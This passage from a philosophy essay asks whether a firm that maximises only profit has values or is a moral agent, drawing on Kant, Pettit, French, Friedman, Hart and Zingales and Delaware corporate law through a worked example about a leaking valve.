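Another version of the amoral view starts from Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative, such as "if you want to catch the train, leave now", applies only if you have the relevant goal, while a categorical imperative applies whatever you want. The duty not to poison people is categorical, so it applies even if you don't care about their health.

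All of the profit-only firm's instructions to itself are hypothetical. When the liability passes 100 million, "if you want profit, leave the valve alone" changes to "if you want profit, repair it". Even if the firm obeyed every duty for a century because obedience was profitable, it would never have acted from duty, and for Kant only acting from duty has moral worth.

Matthew Altman goes further in *The Decomposition of the Corporate Body* (2007), arguing that the moral law can't bind a business because a business has neither inclinations nor the capacity to reason. In his view, corporate policies, like laws, can encourage or discourage actions but can't determine the principles on which employees act. If he is right, neither the valve firm nor a business with a generous charter has moral obligations of its own.

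Kendy Hess replies to this kind of argument in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018). She argues that a corporation can be a moral agent in Kant's sense without being conscious. Kant assesses maxims, the principles on which agents act, and a firm can adopt a maxim through its own procedures. For example, it could adopt "never expose the neighbours to a risk we have hidden from them", check each plan against it and reject any that fail. Hess argues that firms can give themselves such principles and can even act out of respect for the moral law, which many people assume requires feeling.

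A firm that checks its plans in this way might respect the principle or only conform to it. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* points out that, for a robot with built-in moral rules, moral laws merely describe what it will do, so the robot only conforms. Hess's firm has a better claim to be respecting the principle, provided that it adopted the principle for reasons and could find that it had misapplied it.

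But Hess's reply does little to show that a profit-only firm can act from duty. The firm has a maxim, roughly "when a repair costs more than the liability we expect, leave the fault alone, for the sake of profit". A Kantian agent would ask whether everyone could act on that maxim, and would drop it if they could not. The profit-only firm would drop the maxim only if it stopped being profitable. If Hess is right, the firm cannot act from duty because of its rule, and making the firm conscious would not help unless the rule also changed.

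### The sense in which it has exactly one value

To an economist, much of this may seem unnecessary. Decision theorists often use "value" in a thin sense, in which an agent's values are whatever its choices maximise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea a precise form in the 1940s. They considered an agent that has to choose between gambles, and they set four conditions on its preferences:

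- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.

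They proved that if an agent meets these conditions, there is a function *u* such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected *u*. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The profit-only firm meets all four conditions, and its *u* is discounted profit, so in this sense it has exactly one value.

The thin sense is useful because it allows for degrees. Suppose that a firm counts the neighbours' uncompensated losses as a cost, but at a fraction *w* of their full size. In the valve case, the expected uncompensated loss is 10% of (200 − 60) million, or 14 million. The firm will repair the valve if

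10 < 6 + 14*w*

which means that *w* must be above about 0.29. For the profit-only firm, *w* is zero. A firm with a *w* of 0.2 gives the neighbours some weight but still leaves the valve alone. The difference would show if the repair cost 8 million. The firm with a *w* of 0.2 would then pay for it, since 6 + 2.8 is more than 8, and the profit-only firm would not.

Someone who says that the valve firm "values only profit" may just mean that its *w* is zero. That is a reasonable claim, and the second view doesn't contradict it. But the robot has a value in the same sense, since its behaviour fits a function that counts upright cylinders.

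Many people want "value" to mean more than this. *A practical reasoning perspective on corporate integrity* describes scholars and managers as caught between a language of efficiency and a language of "deep values", neither of which can be translated into the other. It argues that treating values as preferences doesn't solve the problem. In the thicker sense of "value", people can be mistaken about their values. For example, a man who has devoted his life to his career may come to think that it was never worth it. If the owners of the valve firm replaced "profit" with "tonnes shipped" in its decision rule, we could use the thin account to conclude that the firm's values had changed, but not to judge whether the firm had been wrong before.

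### Does choosing the means require valuing the end?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard makes an argument that might close the gap between the two senses. It starts from the principle that if you have an end, you ought to take the means to it. Korsgaard argues that a principle can tell you what you ought to do only if you could fail to follow it. If your end is whatever you are most strongly moved to pursue, then not taking the means only shows that you were pursuing something else, so you can never fail to follow the principle. Having an end must therefore involve a commitment that still applies when you aren't living up to it. Korsgaard concludes that you can make that commitment only if you regard the end as good, or at least as something you have reason to pursue.

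If the liability rises to 101 million and the directors, out of laziness, still don't repair the valve, it is natural to say that the firm has made a mistake by its own standards. On Korsgaard's argument, if that is literally true, the firm must be committed to profit as something worth pursuing, and so must value it in more than the thin sense. This is awkward for Ladd, whose ideal organisation is perfectly rational about means but has no view about whether its ends are worth anything.

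Ladd's defenders have two good replies. One is that the standard may come from outside the firm. A heart that stops pumping has failed at its function, although it was never committed to anything. Similarly, the owners may set the firm's standard, as an engineer sets the robot's.

The other reply uses a different account of the principle, defended by the philosopher John Broome. On this account, it is irrational to intend an end, believe that some step is necessary for it, and not intend that step. You can avoid this irrationality by intending the step or giving up the end, whether or not the end is good. Someone trying to beat a phone game she considers worthless can still choose her moves rationally. Korsgaard might say that the player must see some point in winning while she keeps playing, but that is much less than most people mean by valuing something.

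Korsgaard's argument therefore doesn't refute the second view, but it makes the view harder to combine with the claim that firms literally reason. If the valve firm only calculates, as the robot does, nothing suggests that it regards profit as good. The more its deliberation resembles a person's, with directors who defend the goal and criticise each other for losing sight of it, the harder it is to deny that profit is one of its values. It would be the kind of value the swindler has, and it wouldn't protect the neighbours.

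### What remains without the word "value"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests that people can test whether they disagree only about a word by trying to state their disagreement without using it. If Ladd and an economist did this with "value", most of their dispute would disappear. They would agree about what the firm will do at every level of liability, and they would agree that the neighbours' suffering has no weight of its own in the decision.

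Some of the remaining questions are factual ones about how a particular firm works, such as whether its directors can change the rule and what reasons they may give for doing so. Others are philosophical. Even with the ban, Korsgaard and Broome would disagree about what an agent is committed to when it takes the means to an end, and people would disagree about whether an organisation that feels nothing can judge something to be worthwhile.

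The choice of words can also affect what people do after a spill. If they say that the firm values only money, they may blame it for having bad priorities, as they would blame the swindler. If they say that it has no values, they may instead treat it like dangerous machinery and fence it off, adjust it or shut it down without resentment. The thin sense of "values" doesn't settle which response is right, because it applies to both the swindler and the robot.

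## The view that a profit-seeking firm is a moral agent

Resenting a firm makes sense only if it is a moral agent. Philosophers who think some firms are moral agents usually have in mind ordinary companies, which seek profit roughly as people seek a salary. A plumber who works only for the money still has a duty not to flood your kitchen. If a company can understand and act on such a duty as he can, its interest in profit shouldn't exempt it either.

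### Gulf Oil and the uranium cartel

Peter French made the best-known early case for this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He started from a newspaper column in which Tom Wicker blamed Gulf Oil for the energy crisis, and asked what sense it makes to blame a corporation for anything.

French's answer depends on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out the company's posts and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Lecture notes from Youngstown State University compare the structure to chess, with the posts as the pieces and the procedural rules as the moves each piece may make. French also required a decision to fit the company's basic policy, so a properly conducted vote for something wholly at odds with that policy might not count as the company's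 decision.

In French's main example, three Gulf executives must decide whether the company will join a world uranium cartel. (Gulf did take part in one in the early 1970s.) They have many reports, plans and legal opinions from people lower down, which by then reflect little of those people's personal motives. The executives vote in favour, and under the company's rules their votes amount to Gulf's decision to join. Suppose one of them voted yes because he had taken a bribe. French says that this executive did something wrong, but that it was Gulf that joined the cartel, not him. Whether Gulf was to blame for joining is a separate question.

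A profit-only firm easily passes French's test because its policy is very clear. If the directors of the valve firm follow the procedure and choose the most profitable option, the firm intends to leave the valve alone, even if one director voted that way out of spite and another wasn't paying attention. But Danley's chess computer also has intentions in this sense, so French needed more to show that the firm is a moral agent. He later stopped calling corporations moral persons and called them "actors" instead. His example still makes it plausible that a firm can act for a reason that motivated none of the people involved.

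### Rationality and respect

In *Can a Corporation Have a Conscience?* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1982), Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews asked for more than intentions, arguing that moral responsibility in a person combines rationality with respect. A rational person thinks through the alternatives and their consequences, is clear about her aims and pays attention to how she carries them out. A respectful person cares how her decisions affect other people and doesn't treat them merely as tools. Goodpaster and Matthews thought a company could show both traits, because managers can build them into how it sets goals, gathers information and rewards staff. Goodpaster calls this step from persons to companies the principle of moral projection. According to WVU College of Law's *Literature review can a corporation have a conscience* (2013), he and Matthews wanted to hold companies no more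 and no less responsible than people.

Goodpaster and Matthews applied moral projection to a steel company in the American South during the civil rights movement. The College of Charleston course notes *Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews* describe how the chief executive, Weston, worked as a private citizen for black housing and education and tried to desegregate the all-white police force. The company removed barriers to equal opportunity inside its own plants but refused to use its economic power to pressure banks, suppliers and the local government. Goodpaster and Matthews considered this a double standard. You could reject their verdict and still accept moral projection, since a private citizen with that much power over a city might also have good reasons to hold back.

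In *Corporations as persons* (1987), Nani Ranken objects that the analogy between companies and persons fails to account for the motive for moral improvement. Someone who realises that she has treated a friend badly may feel ashamed and want to do better. It's hard to see what could motivate a company in this way, apart from the wishes of the people who work there. Ranken thinks it is more useful to ask how to motivate those people to improve their institutions. She also worries that the analogy encourages people to think that companies, like persons, have intrinsic value. Goodpaster's *The Principle of Moral Projection* (1987) defends the principle against her criticisms and treats the corporation as a participant in ethical dealings.

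Ranken's objection is stronger against a profit-only firm than against an ordinary company. In an ordinary company, a manager who is ashamed of a spill can give that as a reason for a change, and her colleagues may agree. In the valve firm, she would have to show that the change would be profitable. By Goodpaster and Matthews's standards, the valve firm could be fully rational and show no respect for anyone. But the same is true of the swindler, and people blame him. The firm is less blameworthy than he is only if it is unable to respect anyone, whereas he is able to and doesn't.

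### Three conditions for blame

Pettit addresses ability directly in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He argues that people can properly hold an agent responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent faces a choice in which something good or bad, or right or wrong, is at stake (value relevance).
2. It has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options in those terms (value judgement).
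3. It has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgement (value sensitivity).

Pettit later likened such conditions, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, to those in the traditional catechism: grave matter, full knowledge of the guilt and full consent of the will.

The choice about the valve is value-relevant because the neighbours' health depends on it. The firm also has some discretion, which Goodpaster accepts is necessary for responsibility. The repair would leave the firm 4 million worse off on average, and it could choose to bear that loss. It would have a stronger case for saying that competition leaves it no real choice if the repair were certain to bankrupt it.

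For value judgement, Pettit relies on the way groups form any judgement. Members put a claim forward, and the group accepts or rejects it by its usual procedure. Since the members can form moral judgements, they can put those forward too. An engineer at the valve firm could ask the board to accept that it would be wrong to expose the neighbours to the risk without telling them. If the directors vote in favour, the firm has made a moral judgement in the same way as it judges that a leak is likely. (The discursive dilemma means that this judgement might even differ from what most of the directors think, and some constitutions might keep moral questions off the agenda.)

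Value sensitivity is harder to establish, because an individualist can argue that a firm controls nothing:

1. Whatever a firm does, individual people do.
2. Those people control what they do.
3. Two agents can't both control the same act.
4. So the firm doesn't control what it does.

Pettit rejects the third step, using an analogy from physics. Suppose someone heats a sealed flask of water until it boils and the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass at a weak point and broke it. But the boiling also caused the crack, because it made some molecule nearly certain to strike hard enough in the right place, even if that one had missed. The two causes operate at different levels, and neither rules out the other.

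A firm's procedures can play the same role as the boiling. Suppose the valve firm needs a plant manager's signature to postpone the repair, and any manager has a 30% chance of refusing. If one refuses, the firm asks another. With three managers who decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the firm has about a 97% chance of getting a signature. The manager who signs controls whether she signs, and Pettit would hold her responsible for doing so. He would also hold the firm responsible for using a procedure that made a signature likely.

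This answers the objection, but bringing something about isn't enough for blame, since boiling water isn't to blame for breaking a flask. To be blameworthy, a firm must also use its control over its staff in response to its moral judgements. If the valve firm's board concluded that leaving the valve alone was wrong, an ordinary company's procedures might make it likely that someone would repair it. Under the profit-only rule, staff will probably follow the profit ranking whatever the board has concluded. So the firm has a great deal of control over what its staff do, but doesn't use it in the way that value sensitivity requires.

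Whether the firm could act on a moral judgement depends on what an ability is. Pettit considers the idea that the ability to act on moral judgements is a disposition to respond to them reliably, so that any failure is due to a chance disturbance, such as a misfiring in the brain. He argues that people should still blame someone who fails for such a reason, because otherwise blame could not encourage better conduct. But the valve firm would ignore the judgement every time unless acting on it was profitable, so its failure is not due to chance. If the ability is a reliable disposition, this is evidence that the firm lacks it. By the same reasoning, though, a thoroughly ruthless person would also lack it, and few people want to excuse someone for being consistently ruthless.

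### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Pettit also draws on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster in his argument for blaming firms. On 6 March 1987, the ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died.

The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have made sure someone was closing them had gone to the bridge, and the captain assumed the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had dismissed the idea. The official inquiry concluded that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

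Prosecutors later charged the company and several individuals with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990. English courts at the time could convict a company of manslaughter only if a sufficiently senior individual was personally guilty, and the judge found too little evidence against any such person. Pettit thinks this requirement stopped the law from taking the organisation's sloppiness into account. Each person's mistake was fairly small next to 193 deaths, and each person could plead that colleagues worked the same way. This leaves the kind of responsibility gap that Pettit wants people to close by blaming the company as well.

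Even so, a shortage of individual blame doesn't by itself show that the company was at fault. If a freak wave had sunk a well-run ferry, neither the company nor anyone else would have been to blame. The Herald's owners are open to blame because they had received warnings, could see what was at stake and could have fitted the lights. These are roughly the conditions Pettit sets.

The case is weaker evidence about profit-only firms. The lights would have cost a few hundred pounds, so a firm that was good at maximising profit would probably have fitted them. Commercial pressure played some part, since the company had urged officers in a memo to leave Zeebrugge 15 minutes early. But the ferry company was careless, whereas the valve firm's directors know the risk, do the sum correctly and choose to accept a danger to other people. Because these individuals knowingly made the harmful choice, the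 responsibility gap is smaller than in the ferry case.

### Being held to one's word

Pettit's later argument starts from the fact that companies speak for themselves. He calls an agent conversable if it can use words to commit itself, and he argues that people can properly hold any conversable agent responsible.

If you ask a friend whether she intends to come to your party, she normally answers by deciding whether to come, not by studying her past behaviour. If she says she intends to come and then stays at home, she can say that she changed her mind, but she can't plausibly say that she misread her own intention. If she promises to come, she can't use the excuse of having changed her mind either. Giving up these excuses makes her words riskier for her and more credible to you.

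A company makes commitments through people with authority to speak for it. If its officers sign a loan agreement, unhappy shareholders can't get out of the debt by claiming that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended. The company's rules gave the officers authority to decide for it, so their signing was the company's decision. No one would lend to a company that didn't stand by such agreements. Even a firm that cares only about profit therefore has a strong reason to make commitments, and could hardly do business without them.

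Much of what people expect of each other is never spoken. Pettit argues that if you know others expect you not to harm or deceive them, and you do nothing to cancel that expectation, they can hold you to it as if you had given your word. In a 2019 lecture handout, *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, he also argues that you assume responsibility if you let others credit you with shared values and the ability to live up to them.

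This explains why breaking a promise is wrong better than it explains why poisoning a river is wrong. The valve firm could announce that it will repair the valve only if the repair pays, which would cancel any expectation that it will put safety first. It would still be wrong for the firm to poison its neighbours, just as a mugger doesn't gain the right to rob people by announcing his plans. Pettit's argument requires some duties that an agent can't cancel, and those can't come only from what the agent has led others to expect.

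Pettit also imagines a car maker that defends itself by claiming it can't judge whether hiding fatal design flaws is wrong. He replies that the firm must have the concepts of right and wrong to say this, and must therefore be able to make the judgement. This doesn't seem to follow. A colour-blind man can say that he can't tell red from green without contradicting himself. A firm's spokesman could likewise use the word "wrong" correctly in a press release even if nothing in the firm's procedures responded to wrongness.

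Pettit has a better reply to a firm that claims it can make moral judgements but can't ensure that its staff act on them. He argues that most such firms could set up the monitoring and discipline they need, so the lack of these excuses only early failures, perhaps the first one or two. The valve firm has the money and staff to make safety checks effective, but its rule would let it introduce them only if they paid for themselves.

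The valve firm treats promises in a similar way. Suppose it has promised the neighbours that it will repair the valve, and breaking the promise would cost it 3 million in lost business. It still doesn't make the repair, because 6 + 3 is less than 10. If breaking the promise would cost 5 million, it does. The neighbours would be unwise to rely on the firm's promise, but that doesn't show that they can't hold the firm to it. A swindler's promises are no more reliable, and his victims can certainly complain when he breaks them.

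However, Pettit distinguishes holding someone responsible from training a dog with praise and scolding. In a cartoon he mentions, a boss tells a cowering employee, "They tell me, Jones, that you respond well to intimidation." The cartoon is funny because people resent open attempts to condition them and expect reasons instead. A regulator could say the same thing to a profit-only firm without causing offence, since the firm would be concerned only with the size of the fine. So although a profit-only firm can make commitments as a person does, it responds to criticism more like the dog.

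### A point of view that belongs to the firm

In *The Free Will of Corporations (and Other Collectives)* (2014) and related work, Hess argues that a company can have its own rational point of view, a concept she takes from the philosopher Carol Rovane. A rational point of view is a body of commitments about what is true and what matters, which an agent acts on and tries to keep consistent.

Some of these commitments come from formal votes, but Hess allows that others can come from decisions spread across many departments or from gradual changes in a company's culture. For example, the buyers at the valve firm might choose cheaper seals, the personnel office might reward managers for output, and the lawyers might settle complaints quietly. Nobody has decided that output matters more than the neighbours' safety, yet the firm acts on that ranking year after year. Its employees can act on it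 for their own reasons, such as keeping their jobs, and some of them may find it appalling.

On this account, a firm's commitments can differ from its written rule. If managers throughout the valve firm had repaired dangerous valves for twenty years without asking whether doing so was profitable, and had trained their successors to do the same, the firm would be committed to safety whatever its charter said, and it would no longer be a profit-only firm. Similarly, a company could be a profit-only firm even if its statement of values listed other aims.

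A profit-only firm would have many commitments about facts but only one about what matters. Hess's view makes it easier to see how that one commitment could belong to the firm, and so how the firm itself could be blamed and not just its staff. People often revise their values when two of them conflict, as when a man who values both his career and his children realizes that work has made him miss too many school plays. A profit-only firm could learn that it was wrong about the cost of a spill, but it would have no other value that could give it a reason to care less about profit.

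### Inability or choice?

In *Corporations and Morality* (1982), Donaldson set two requirements for a corporation to be a moral agent. It must be able to use moral reasons in making decisions, and its decision-making process must be able to control its policies and rules as well as its particular acts. The second requirement rules out an organisation that could see that a rule was harmful but could not change it.

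Both requirements concern what a corporation is able to do, so a firm doesn't fail them just by ranking its options by profit. Similarly, a landlord might resolve to think only about rent and evict a family in midwinter. While he keeps to his resolution, the family's situation doesn't affect what he does. But he understands what he is doing and could drop the resolution, so nobody would say it had made him incapable of mercy.

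The valve firm is like the landlord if its directors can replace the profit-only rule by an ordinary vote and can understand the moral reasons for doing so. The change would rank badly under the rule because it would cost money, but the firm's constitution, not the rule, determines what the board can do. If the directors changed the rule out of concern for the neighbours, the firm would no longer be a profit-only firm. That doesn't mean it was unable to change before, just as a liar's first honest answer doesn't mean he was previously unable to tell the truth.

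But if the rule were the firm's entire decision-making process, and no one could suspend or amend it, the firm would fail both of Donaldson's requirements. Any blame for the valve would then fall on the people who set the firm up or kept it running.

An individualist will say that only the directors are to blame in the landlord-like case, because the power to change the rule is theirs. But they have that power only when they act through the firm's procedures. If the three directors agreed informally that the firm should care about its neighbours, but never took the matter to a board meeting, the rule would not change.

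## The view that profit is a means to other ends

Most shareholders want money as a means to something else, such as a pension or school fees, though some misers want it for its own sake. On the fourth view, profit is hardly anyone's final end, so finding the values behind a firm means asking what its profit is for.

### Friedman's executives

The economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) starts from what the owners of a business want, although people often cite him for the view that a business should care about nothing except profit. Elrick and Thies point out that the exact sentence "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits" appears only once in his writings, as the headline of that article.

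Friedman argued that only people can have responsibilities, and that an executive's main responsibility at work is to the owners who employ him. He should run the business as they wish, which "generally will be to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. If the founders set up a hospital or a school instead, the manager's job is to provide that service. In both cases he is their agent in the legal sense, meaning he acts on their behalf.

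Friedman argued that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. He compared this to a tax, because the executive decides who pays, how much and for what, although no voter chose him. An executive who cares about pollution can donate part of his salary or resign. Friedman did not object to a sole owner giving up profit for a cause, because that owner is spending his own money.

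The comparison with a tax assumes that the money belongs to the shareholders. If the neighbours have a right not to be put in danger, the shareholders have no claim to the 4 million that the valve firm saves by skipping the repair. Friedman also doubted that executives know enough to pursue social goals, such as reducing inflation. That doubt seems fair about inflation but not about the valve, which nobody knows better than the firm's own engineers.

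Friedman's ideal company is also not quite a profit-only firm, because he treated the rules of society as limits. Suppose the law bans running the plant with a worn valve, and the firm is certain to be fined 1 million if it does. A profit-only firm would pay the fine, because the fine plus its expected liability of 6 million is less than the 10 million cost of the repair, but Friedman's executive would have to make the repair.

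"Ethical custom" might require the repair even without a ban, if the custom is that decent people don't knowingly endanger their neighbours. Hart and Zingales note that Friedman never explained the phrase. His remarks on pollution suggest he didn't mean it to require much.

### When profit serves everyone

A different answer is that the purpose of profit is to benefit society, whatever the owners want. A firm makes a profit by selling something for more than it spends on materials and labour. If its customers, workers and suppliers all have good alternatives, they will deal with it only if they benefit, so the profit is a sign that the firm has made something worth more than what it used up.

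In the 1950s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved precise versions of this idea. Suppose no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, and there is a market for everything people care about, including clean water and protection against every risk. If firms then maximise profit and consumers buy what they prefer, no other arrangement could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The result might still be very unfair, since one family could end up with nearly everything.

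In *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy*, Lipton (2025) describes how a looser version of the argument became the standard defence of American corporate law. After the Second World War, people trusted executives to run companies for the benefit of the whole community. That trust faded after the business scandals of the 1960s and 1970s, and many people came to think that a duty to make money for shareholders would be a better check on executives. Contracts and regulation were supposed to protect workers, customers and neighbours. Defenders of this system add that profit is easy to measure, whereas a manager with several goals can excuse almost any result.

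The argument would work for the valve if the courts made the firm pay for all 200 million of the harm, but they charge it only 60 million. With full liability, the firm would make the same choice about this valve, or any other, as someone who counted all the harm, whatever the repair cost.

Raising the liability to 200 million might not be enough. If the firm's assets are worth 50 million, it can't lose more than that, so the expected cost of leaving the valve alone is at most 5 million. The penalty may also come decades late, as it did for DuPont.

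A profit-only firm also has a reason to prevent the reform. Under the stricter law, its cheapest option would be the repair, at 10 million, while under the present law it expects to pay 6 million. It would therefore spend up to 4 million on lobbying to keep the present law. Such lobbying is a serious problem for the efficiency argument. A defence lawyer can work only for her client because the trial as a whole aims at justice, but this justification fails if she can bribe the judge.

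### An owner who lives downstream

Even the owners can lose when their company maximises profit. Suppose a woman owns 0.1% of the valve firm and lives in one of the 1,000 households downstream of the plant. Skipping the repair makes the firm 4 million richer on average, and her share of that is 4,000. But the households' expected uncompensated loss is 14 million, or 14,000 each, so she is 10,000 worse off on average. She would need to own more than 0.35% of the firm to gain overall.

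Hart and Zingales mention that a General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may want lower prices, and one who works there may want higher wages, even if either costs the company some profit. Someone who owns shares in two rival firms gains little when one ruins the other.

Other shareholders live far from the river and still care about it. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution wouldn't want her company to do the same. Friedman would reply that the company should make the money and let her spend it on good causes. That works for charity, since she can donate as well as the company can, but not when the profit and the harm are inseparable. If the valve firm paid out the 4 million it saved, its shareholders couldn't use it to undo 14 million of expected harm. Hart and Zingales therefore think that companies should maximise their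 shareholders' welfare, which includes their moral concerns, and that shareholders should vote on questions like this one.

In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others some weight between 0 and 1, which they call λ, whenever she feels responsible for the decision. She votes for the cleaner option if

λ > (profit lost by choosing it) / (harm it prevents)

For the valve, this is 4/14, or about 0.29, the same threshold as for the weight *w* in the firm's own decision rule. The firm repairs the valve if people with a λ above 0.29 own more than half of the shares.

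But selling shares might lead to a different result than voting. Suppose the whole firm is worth 100 million if investors expect it to make the repair, and 104 million if they don't. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a valuation of 102 million. He adds that if he gets control, he will force out anyone who refused, at a valuation of 101 million. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision won't affect the outcome. If the bid fails, she will have sold at 102 and can buy back at 100. If it succeeds, she gets 102 instead of 101. So she sells, even if she would have voted for the repair, and the bidder makes 2 million by cancelling it.

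Nobody can make money by buying a dirty firm and cleaning it up, because the bidder would have to pay 104 million for a firm that would then be worth 100 million. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". They think it has weakened because American companies can now use legal defences that effectively force a bidder to win a vote first.

The model depends on people feeling much less responsible when their own choice is unlikely to matter. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households didn't answer the door after being warned that a fundraiser might call. This suggests that people avoid decisions that would test their generosity. It gives the assumption some support, but it isn't evidence about how people treat their shares. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) they add that shareholders have increasingly pushed companies to act on environmental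 and social issues, sometimes at a cost to market value.

### Solving other people's problems

The management writer Peter Drucker argued in *The Practice of Management* (1954) that the purpose of a business is to create a customer, and that profit is a test of whether the business is succeeding and a condition of its survival. He remarked that even archangels, with no personal interest in money, would have to worry about profitability if they sat on company boards.

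Edward Freeman, who developed stakeholder theory in the 1980s, compares profit to red blood cells, which people need to survive but do not live for. He thinks a company should create value for everyone with a stake in it, including its workers, suppliers and neighbours. Colin Mayer argues in *Prosperity* (2018) and later work that a company's purpose is to solve the problems of people and the planet profitably, without profiting from causing new ones. The valve firm would fail his test however useful its products were, because part of its profit comes from endangering other people.

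Many executives say they see profit as a means to other ends. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* notes that the statement listed shareholders last. But such a statement is easy to sign, and a firm that seeks only profit would also sign it if it expected good publicity.

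Elaine Sternberg rejects these theories in *Just Business* (1994). She argues that the defining purpose of business is to maximise the long-term value of the firm to its owners by selling goods or services. In her view, an organisation that puts something else first may be admirable, but it is a charity or a club, not a business. She also requires what she calls ordinary decency, which includes honesty and fairness and rules out violence, partly because long-term trade depends on trust. A profit-only firm would also take profits in the distant future into account, so the decency requirement is what separates her ideal business from it.

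Sternberg is right that "solving problems" is vague. Even a cigarette company solves a problem when it relieves smokers' cravings. But the owners of the valve firm can't use her definition to decide what to do. Even if they accept that the purpose of a business is by definition to make money, they can ask whether they ought to be running one that only does that.

### What the law asks of directors

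Company directors sometimes say that the law gives them no choice but to pursue profit. This idea usually comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company was extremely profitable. He wanted to build a huge new plant and sell cars more cheaply, and he spoke of spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued him.

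The court wrote that people set up and run a business corporation "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Rhee (2023) calls the remark gratuitous. The court ordered Ford to pay a dividend, but Kawaguchi explains that it refused to stop him from building the plant.

Ford's generosity may itself have been a means to profit. Roe (2021) points out in *Dodge v. Ford* that the company had a very profitable monopoly, needed cash for the plant, and paid its workers well partly to keep unions out. If Ford had said in court that he was protecting monopoly profits, he would have damaged the brand with workers and car buyers. Friedman thought that talk of social responsibility was often a cloak for seeking profit.

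Delaware law matters more today because so many large American companies incorporate there. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, a classified-advertising site that the two men who controlled it ran largely as a community service. eBay owned 28.4% of the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that the two men had issued new shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just too little to elect one of the three directors. They had also adopted a "rights plan", which makes it very expensive for an unwelcome investor to buy more shares. The court cancelled both measures but let them keep a change to the board's terms of office that also prevented eBay from electing a director, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

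The judge held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) opens with the passage in which he wrote, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." But he didn't order craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements.

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court seemed more permissive. The family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. The majority held that a federal law on religious freedom protected companies like this one, and rejected the idea that for-profit corporations must pursue profit at the expense of everything else. The decision is compatible with *eBay*, because the family owned the whole company and agreed about what it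 was for, whereas craigslist had a minority shareholder who wanted a return. Both results also fit Friedman's principle that executives should do what the owners want.

Scholars still argue about how strict the duty is. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, thinks the Delaware courts settled the question long ago in favour of stockholders, and finds it shocking that eminent professors deny it. In July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, the Court of Chancery restated the strict view that directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders. They may consider other people "only instrumentally", a phrase quoted in Greco and Guarnera (2026), *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. Delaware changed its corporate law in 2025, and its Supreme Court upheld the changes in February 2026, but JD Supra's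 *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes them as rules about deals with controlling stockholders, which is a separate issue from the duty to maximise value.

Directors also owe this duty to stockholders only as investors in that one company. A Meta shareholder argued that because most of the company's investors own shares across the whole economy, its directors should avoid harming the economy for Meta's benefit. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the claim, although he accepted that a firm can profit by polluting if no law makes it bear the cost. Under this rule, the duty that the valve firm's directors owe the woman downstream covers her shares but not her water.

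In practice, directors have a lot of freedom. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have nothing personal to gain from it. The valve firm's directors could repair the valve and explain that a spill would ruin the firm's reputation, and a lawsuit against them would almost certainly fail. A lawsuit would be more likely to succeed if they recorded in the minutes that the repair would never benefit the stockholders. Hart and Zingales discuss Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of a medicine fifty-fold and said that Delaware law obliged him to maximise returns. They think he was wrong, because he could easily have defended a lower price as a way to protect the company's reputation.

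Delaware courts also forbid directors to break the law knowingly, even when doing so would be profitable. So the law does not require anyone to run a strictly profit-only firm, which would break the law whenever it expected to gain more than the penalty would cost.

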